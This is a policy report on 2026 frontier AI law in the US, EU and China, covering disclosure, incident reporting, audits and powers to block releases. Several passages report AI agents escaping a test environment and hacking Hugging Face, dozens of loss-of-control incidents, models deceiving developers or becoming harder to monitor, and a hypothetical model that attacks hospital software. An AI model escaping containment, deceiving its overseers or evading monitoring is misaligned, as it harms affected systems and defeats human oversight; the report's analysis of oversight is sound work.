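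New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. The law covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The 72-hour deadline gives officials early notice, but a report written that soon will often contain little about the cause.

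Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the New York and California laws, and suggests that the three together could become a national standard in practice. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, required of large frontier developers from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

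The audit fills a gap that critics saw in California's SB 53 from the start. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so the state would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. An annual audit is more regular, but it also has limits. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar proposal from OpenAI, observes that each company hires and pays its own auditor, that few firms are qualified to do the work, and that an audit of compliance with the company's own framework does not check whether its published reports are complete or its redactions justified. Because there are about five companies to cover, the institute thinks the government might do the job faster and more independently itself.

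### What disclosure secured in 2026

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so the record covers one year and one state. Two policy institutes reviewed the approach that autumn and largely supported it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, compares all three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, presents California's SB 53 as a way to avoid writing rules so early that they may entrench bad policy or so late that people may be left exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims.

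Singer and colleagues also say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. How well the law works will depend on choices still to be made about which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. The events of 2026 support the concern about incidents in particular.

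Publication helped outsiders catch a possible breach. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, then checked the documents that OpenAI released with its models. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the ratings were missing for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

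OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control, which had been in the news all summer. If the watchdog is right, the law helped outsiders catch the company breaking a written promise. They did so within days of Astra's release, but by then the first of the three models had been out for about three months without the promised ratings. The episode also shows that such a law gives companies an incentive to promise less, because a company with weaker commitments could have done the same thing without breaking them.

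Incident reporting did worse. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face said that they accessed five customer datasets. The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), even though most people would expect a law on frontier AI safety to cover such an event.

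SB 53's definitions help explain why. Some of its categories require death or bodily injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An attack that exposed data but physically hurt nobody can fall outside both. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Newsom's decision to veto Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in favour of a narrower law. The public learned of the attack anyway because OpenAI disclosed it.

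A lower threshold alone would not have produced a prompt report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents were getting out. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery and may never start for a company with poor monitoring, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

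California learned more once it used its power to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This suggests that voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents the company knew about. It does not establish that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, since many of the incidents may have fallen below the threshold. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling the investigation.

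The lawsuit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair-competition law carries a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, though the state also wants court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct. General law gave California a way to respond to an event that its AI law had missed, but the state took four months to file the case, and the court has not yet ruled.

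Even when a company files a report, the public may not see it. CalMatters (2025) found that nobody can obtain SB 53's incident reports through a public-records request. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with redactions, and the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keeps useful details from attackers, but it also prevents these reports from influencing companies through their reputation or customers, the channels OpenAI's blueprint relies on. Only officials can act on the reports, and LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. If a company deletes an agent's logs before anyone asks for them, officials may never find out why the agent escaped.

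Governments can share the information more widely without publishing it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. European officials may also pass some reports to their American counterparts under the EU's AI Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has disclosed at least one case to both the EU's AI Office and the public, but cautions that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits.

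In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposal would limit serious incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack but might miss a different kind of accident.

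The request also revealed a gap in OpenAI's own federal plan. The June blueprint would require reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The compulsory CAISI test would not have helped either, because a developer could submit a model at any point before public release, and these agents escaped while the company was still running its own tests. The blueprint's periodic assessments of internal deployments and monitoring practices come closest to covering the July attack, but CAISI has not yet written the standards for them or certified the assessors.

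## How would a power to block a release work?

A veto is meant to stop a developer from releasing a model despite a serious warning, which compulsory testing alone cannot do. Its drafters have to decide when the government can intervene, who must prove what, whether officials can act without a judge, how long a block lasts and which models it covers. The American proposals differ on these points. The European Union and China already have such powers, which also differ from each other.

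### The choices behind a veto

The choice between prior approval and an emergency order determines what happens when officials do nothing. A separate choice, who bears the burden of proof, decides the outcome when officials test a model carefully and still can't tell whether it is safe. Suppose testers examine 20 models and judge 12 acceptable, two dangerous and six uncertain. If developers must prove safety, the government blocks the six uncertain models as well as the two dangerous ones. If the government must prove danger, it blocks only the two dangerous ones.

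A law can assign the burden of proof separately from the type of veto. It could require a permit but oblige the agency to grant one unless it can show that the model is dangerous. It could also let an agency suspend a model on suspicion and require the company to prove that it has fixed the problem.

Whether the agency can act alone or has to go to court determines who is harmed by delay. If the agency issues an order itself, the model goes off the market at once and the company has to sue to get it back. The model normally stays available during the case if the agency has to sue. A few weeks of public access to Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, might be enough for the harm to occur. One compromise is an order that takes effect immediately but lapses unless a court confirms it.

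An expiry date has a similar effect. Officials have to justify the block again or let it end, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, whereas without an expiry date the company has to persuade them to lift it.

A recall works only if the company still controls the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have a copy, and an order can only stop the company from distributing more. A veto on such a model has to come before release. A law that regulates only release or sale still leaves a company free to use a blocked model internally, in its own research.

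### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is detailed about testing but leaves much of the veto's design to lawmakers. It covers only developers above its thresholds for compute and for AI revenue or research spending. A government agency would review these thresholds at least once a year. Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

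They would publish their findings in two main kinds of document. A risk report, due at least every six months, would assess the models a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A system card, a technical account of a particular model, would accompany a general release if the model was materially more capable in one of the four areas than anything the company had deployed before, or if its safeguards were materially weaker than those on a comparable earlier model. Routine updates would not need a system card. A developer could also make a series of improvements that were each too small to require one, but the next risk report would have to account for their combined effect.

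Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and ask the developer questions. It would then publish a review of the rigour of the developer's analysis, the redactions, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published.

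Anthropic concedes that there is no mature supply of such evaluators. It also expects some companies to go "evaluator shopping" for the least demanding one. Agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. These measures would address the objection that, under state-required audits, each company picks and pays its own auditor.

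The agency could act when it identified one of four violations.

| Violation | What the agency would need to establish |
|---|---|
| Missing documents or evaluation | The developer did not complete or publish something the law required |
| Unsuitable evaluator | The evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications |
| Inadequate evaluation | The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly |
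| Significant remaining risk | The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards |

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework doesn't require the outside evaluation to be complete before a launch. Suppose a developer judges the risk of its model Petrel acceptable and puts it on sale on 1 May, and the outside evaluator's critical review appears in August. Petrel will have been available for three months before the agency has a violation to act on. The agency could stop the company from releasing Petrel's successor, but could restrict Petrel itself only in an extreme case. For the agency to stop the 1 May launch, lawmakers would have to require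 an independent evaluation before release.

Anthropic offers three safeguards against misuse of these powers. Under court enforcement, the agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. For imminent catastrophes, lawmakers could allow a provisional remedy that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it, or they could fast-track the lawsuit. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. A rule of consistent treatment would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies through expedited judicial review.

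Cabined discretion would change the agency's job the most. Suppose the evaluator rates Petrel's risk as low, and intelligence officials then learn that a criminal gang is using the model to plan attacks on hospitals. Even if the agency were certain that Petrel was dangerous, that would not be a violation, so it could act only by showing that the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access. Officials would be tempted to attack the evaluator's work when their real concern was the model. The restriction would matter much less if a government body did the evaluating, which Anthropic describes as the ideal, because the government's own finding could then count as the fourth violation.

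These safeguards would prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 directive only if Congress applied them to export controls too.

Lawmakers could adopt only part of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic recommends penalties for false statements, fines for skipping required evaluations, and whistleblower protection under any design. It presents the blocking powers only as "possible approaches", whose remedies and safeguards can be "mixed and matched", and says governments could begin with a lighter version. Congress could choose fines, lawsuits and limited agency discretion, which would amount to a disclosure law with penalties. It could also create a strong veto by letting the agency ban models directly based on its own judgment of the risk. Both designs fit the framework, so a lawmaker who endorses it commits to little about how strong the blocking power should be.

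### Aviation and the case for a decision before launch

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a model fell short of high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The power would cover only the framework's four risks, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

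This is a change from the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in 2025. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the most important ones. He says Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95 percent of the compliance effort into things that turned out to matter very little. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview made the danger of cyberattacks clear, and that the same may soon be true of biological risks. The next law could still have the problem he describes, and a statute is harder to revise than a company policy.

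The essay's aviation comparison combines two FAA powers, certification and grounding. A new type of airliner cannot enter service until the manufacturer shows that its design meets the requirements and the FAA certifies it. The FAA can also ground aircraft that are already flying, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019, after two crashes, until November 2020. Anthropic's framework is closer to grounding than to certification, because a developer may release a model without permission. With cabined discretion, the AI agency would have even less freedom than the FAA, which can ground an aircraft on its own judgement. The analogy therefore supports a stronger regime than the framework requires.

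Amodei does not expect the analogy to hold forever. He thinks governments may need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, but he advises against adopting such measures yet.

Sexton's design for Third Way centres on a decision before launch, which Anthropic's framework lacks. Before each new frontier model came out, an independent evaluation would have to determine whether it was safe to release. Evaluation would also take place during development and after release, and intelligence agencies would contribute classified information. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. For Petrel, that could mean hospital security teams used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems while the public waited, so a block would do less harm.

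Sexton argues that, as far as possible, decisions "to block or release a model must be time-bound and reversible". His time limits would apply to clearances as well as blocks, although people usually ask for such limits to protect companies. Limiting clearances makes sense for software whose risk changes after launch. Testers might clear Petrel in May, for example, and someone might publish a new jailbreak in August. Once the clearance expired, testers would have to look at the model again.

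He gives no time limits, however, and doesn't say what would happen when a block expired. If the model could then go on sale, a company could simply wait. If the model stayed off the market until someone made a new decision, the time limit would do little to protect the company. A block is also easier to reverse than a release, particularly once a developer has published the weights.

Sexton leaves open who would decide. CAISI is the simpler choice, because it is a government body and could use classified information more easily. But he worries that it could become as slow as the Food and Drug Administration, and that a White House could interfere with its decisions. The alternative is licensed private auditors, the independent verification organizations that appear in some bills in Congress. They might be better insulated from politics, but the AI companies would pay them, and they would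 have a harder time getting classified information. Either way, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year.

### What approval regulation assumes

Political scientists have studied this kind of gatekeeping for decades, mostly in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it approval regulation. Under their definition, a firm must test its product before it takes a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. This excludes laws that require tests but don't have anyone decide based on the results, as well as market barriers that don't depend on testing.

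The two features strengthen each other. Because the regulator needs data for its decision, it can insist on how firms produce it. Firms that need permission will also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests, and comparatively little from the decision. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they earn more from new products than old ones and will soon submit another application. That incentive could be even stronger for AI companies that release several models a year.

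But drug approval also depends on conditions that people rarely notice because medicine has long met them. Carpenter and Ezell list these conditions and ask how far frontier AI meets each one.

| Condition | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | A drug is an identifiable molecule | Further training or added software can change what a model does |
| The regulator knows the firms | A named sponsor submits each application | The main developers are known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
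| Tests can measure the risk | Trials estimate the rate of known harms, such as liver damage | Some harms have never happened, and warning signs are not well established |
| Outsiders can see the testing | Sponsors register drugs under study, and hospitals take part in trials | Much testing takes place inside the company, with uneven records |
| Outsiders can see the development | Selling an unapproved drug to patients through the health system is difficult | A company can build and use a model without announcing it |

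Measurement is the hardest of these problems to fix. If a drug seriously damages the liver in one patient in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 patients should produce about three cases, and doctors know what to look for. Testers can't run a similar trial to see how often releasing a model leads to an epidemic, so they have to measure what the model can do and then reason about what someone might do with it.

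Regulators can also test only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they do not conclude that regulators should assume the worst, because almost any model would fail if an imagined catastrophe were enough to block it.

Unlike a drug that fails its trials, which usually goes unused and harms nobody, an AI model that fails a test can still be stolen or used by the developer's staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models. The two authors therefore ask whether approval should be required earlier, for large training runs or for operating a large data centre. Training on that scale would be hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power, which would help a regulator find developers who had not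 come forward, except in countries that did not cooperate.

Even the Food and Drug Administration has trouble enforcing conditions after it approves a drug. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, five years later, firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs approved in 2008. A government that cleared an AI model on condition that its developer did more testing could expect similar trouble unless the clearance expired, as Sexton proposes.

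None of this makes approval impossible, as the paper acknowledges. American drug law began in 1906 with only a power to remove dangerous drugs from the market, and Congress added review before sale decades later, as pharmacology and statistics were developing. AI regulation might follow the same path, starting with testing and emergency orders and adding approval once the tests were good enough. The small number of frontier developers already makes supervision easier. But drug law improved only after disasters, and the paper acknowledges that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, so the case for waiting is strongest for harms that a country can recover from.

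### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

EU law lets a developer release a general-purpose AI model without permission but gives officials powers to intervene. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models and has its broadest powers over those with "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic uses.

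The powers escalate in steps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, all except the interim measures have been available since 2 August 2026, and the rules for interim measures entered into force on 10 August.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies with the Act | First requests sent on 24 August, with more to OpenAI and Anthropic after their safety incidents |
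| Evaluate a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | None announced |
| Request fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | When there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | None announced |

The European Commission's *Article 91* provides the basic power to request documents. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. An alert from the EU's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation, but the launch of a new model does not trigger one automatically, and the model stays on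 sale if the AI Office does nothing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could watch the tests and might train its next model to pass them.

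An evaluation may lead to a negotiation. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition. Before requesting anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. In Petrel's case, the likely result would be a binding promise to limit the hacking functions, which the company would offer to avoid a recall.

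The implementing regulation adds a faster power that could stop a model before anyone in Europe can use it. In an urgent case, the Commission may prohibit a developer from putting the model on the market based on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. The Commission needs this finding even if the model is dangerous. A breach would probably not be hard to find in Petrel's case, since the Act requires developers of such models to reduce systemic risks and an attacker could get past Petrel's safeguards in an afternoon.

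Companies have fewer written protections against this order than against a fine. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The clause on interim measures sets no expiry date and does not mention a prior hearing, although a developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The developer might argue that the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to create a power to issue orders when the Act itself refers to requests.

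So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers, requesting information. It sent its first letters three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

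By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those proceedings would be a step towards fines, but the Commission can evaluate a model or request a recall without opening them first.

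One reason for caution is that lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A power to restrict, withdraw or recall a product is poorly suited to a model that its developer has never put on sale. The EU may therefore have the same gap as American proposals that apply only from public release.

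Capacity is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups urge EU leaders to move on from information requests to evaluations and, where needed, market removal and fines. They add that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking. After four months, the Commission has shown that it is willing to ask questions, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the threat of recall changes what developers release.

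### China's filing system

China requires clearance before launch, but mainly for a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

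"Filing" works in practice like prior approval, though the name suggests compulsory reporting. The provider submits its assessment to the regulator's local office, which can question the company and test the model before sending the file to the national office. A public chatbot must complete this process before it launches. An app that only uses another company's filed model needs a simpler registration. The regulator had accepted about 300 filings by the end of 2024, so prior approval can handle a large number of products if the tests are standardised.

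A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists the 31 risks the tests look for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in services with special safety needs. The first group includes violence, pornography, and content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image.

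The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To discourage blanket censorship, it may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 500 questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The standard also requires providers to sample each source of training data before using it and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.

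These thresholds are clear, and a company can check them itself before applying. The regulator can set them because it mostly cares about what a model writes, which testers can read and count. The standard tells providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for any of these. Petrel could refuse the right political questions, answer the permitted ones and complete its filing without anyone testing whether it could hack into a hospital's computers. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the company could use Petrel internally without filing.

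## What would the bills in Congress require?

The European Union and China can already keep an AI model off their markets, but Congress has only proposals for such a power. Neither of the two that describe their powers in the most detail combines mandatory testing with a power to block models that test badly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model but would not require developers to submit models for government testing. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing, but poor results alone would not trigger its ban on release.

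| Proposal | Who examines what | When | Who can stop a release, and on what proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Private auditors examine the developer's safety practices | Yearly; for the biggest developers, at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; its co-sponsor announced an update on 19 November |
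| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Licensed private auditors examine the developer's safety practices | Not tied to a release | No emergency power; officials can seek fines and court injunctions for violations | Discussion draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | The Energy Department tests the model | Before deployment | Release is unlawful if the developer has not taken part; no proof of danger needed | Introduced in the Senate |
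| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, 2026 | An AI Safety Board gets access to the model | From 45 days before release | Early access does not by itself stop a release | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

### Who would fall under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

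| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
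| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the safety framework is good enough |

The upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory with almost no revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent. It could build models for its own research without writing a framework, hiring an auditor or sending the government regular reports on internal risk. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could still order it to stop.

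The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and receive the reports. This official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic thinks they may, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

Registration would work partly like a licence, because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous.

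### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. California's SB 53 requires a similar document but lets companies choose modest commitments. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

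How much this adds depends on rules that nobody has written. The bill lists the subjects the minimum requirements must address but doesn't set how strict those requirements must be. Suppose the rules required every framework to rule out releasing a model whose safeguards an ordinary user could defeat in an afternoon. Releasing Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, would then be unlawful, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. If the rules only required companies to describe how they decide whether to release a model, Petrel's developer could still choose to release it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which suggests the weaker version.

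The bill would require two kinds of audit. Every year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate. This second audit would address the complaint that a company can pass a compliance audit by promising little in its framework.

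A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a licensed auditor estimated that a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $10 billion, and would produce $50 billion in benefits. The model would pass on a simple reading of this standard. The auditor would not have to consider whether the people at risk were the ones who benefited.

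The licensed auditor would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to send the Under Secretary a full account within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have to file a supplemental report within a week. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

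A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to retain a licensed auditor, withholding access or misreporting its response. However, the July text does not plainly require developers to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to add that requirement, since the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a developer would probably challenge a broad reading of that phrase.

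The bill would give auditors mixed incentives. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The stronger threat is losing their licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models they had verified fell short, unless they had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Auditors would therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing. They would also have reason to keep their clients happy, because developers choose which licensed auditor to retain and very few developers are this large. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes a requirement that the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

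These requirements would take time to start. If a bill with these terms became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of August. If the first auditor able to take a client got its licence on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an auditor. If no qualified auditor applied, the duty to hire one would never begin.

Incident reporting would start sooner and apply to developers of every size. They would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Loss of control counts even if it causes no injury or damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that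 breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether a milder case counts.

As with California's deadline, the time limit would not start until the developer noticed the problem. Large developers' frameworks would have to cover how they identify incidents, so the minimum requirements could include monitoring. One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a more direct approach. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he was pushing for new language on containing models in response to the Hugging Face attack.

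The bill's rules on secrecy are better developed than those in OpenAI's blueprint. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from public reports, but they would have to justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction in a licensed auditor's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to rule on it within 30 days. Protection for employees is weaker. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the new rules. Any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, but the bill doesn't protect employees who do so from being fired.

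### The emergency order, step by step

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if the Secretary found that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers all three tiers of developer and applies to training and internal use as well as release. An order could be partial or conditional. For example, the Secretary could forbid public access to Petrel's hacking functions while letting hospital security teams keep them, or prohibit the release only until a particular safeguard was in place.

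The trigger is unclear because the bill requires the risk to be "present or impending" but does not say how soon the harm must follow. On a literal reading, a risk can be present even if the harm is years away, so any dangerous model already on the market might qualify. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant, and require evidence that the harm itself was close. For Petrel, the government would then need something like intelligence that a gang was preparing to use it.

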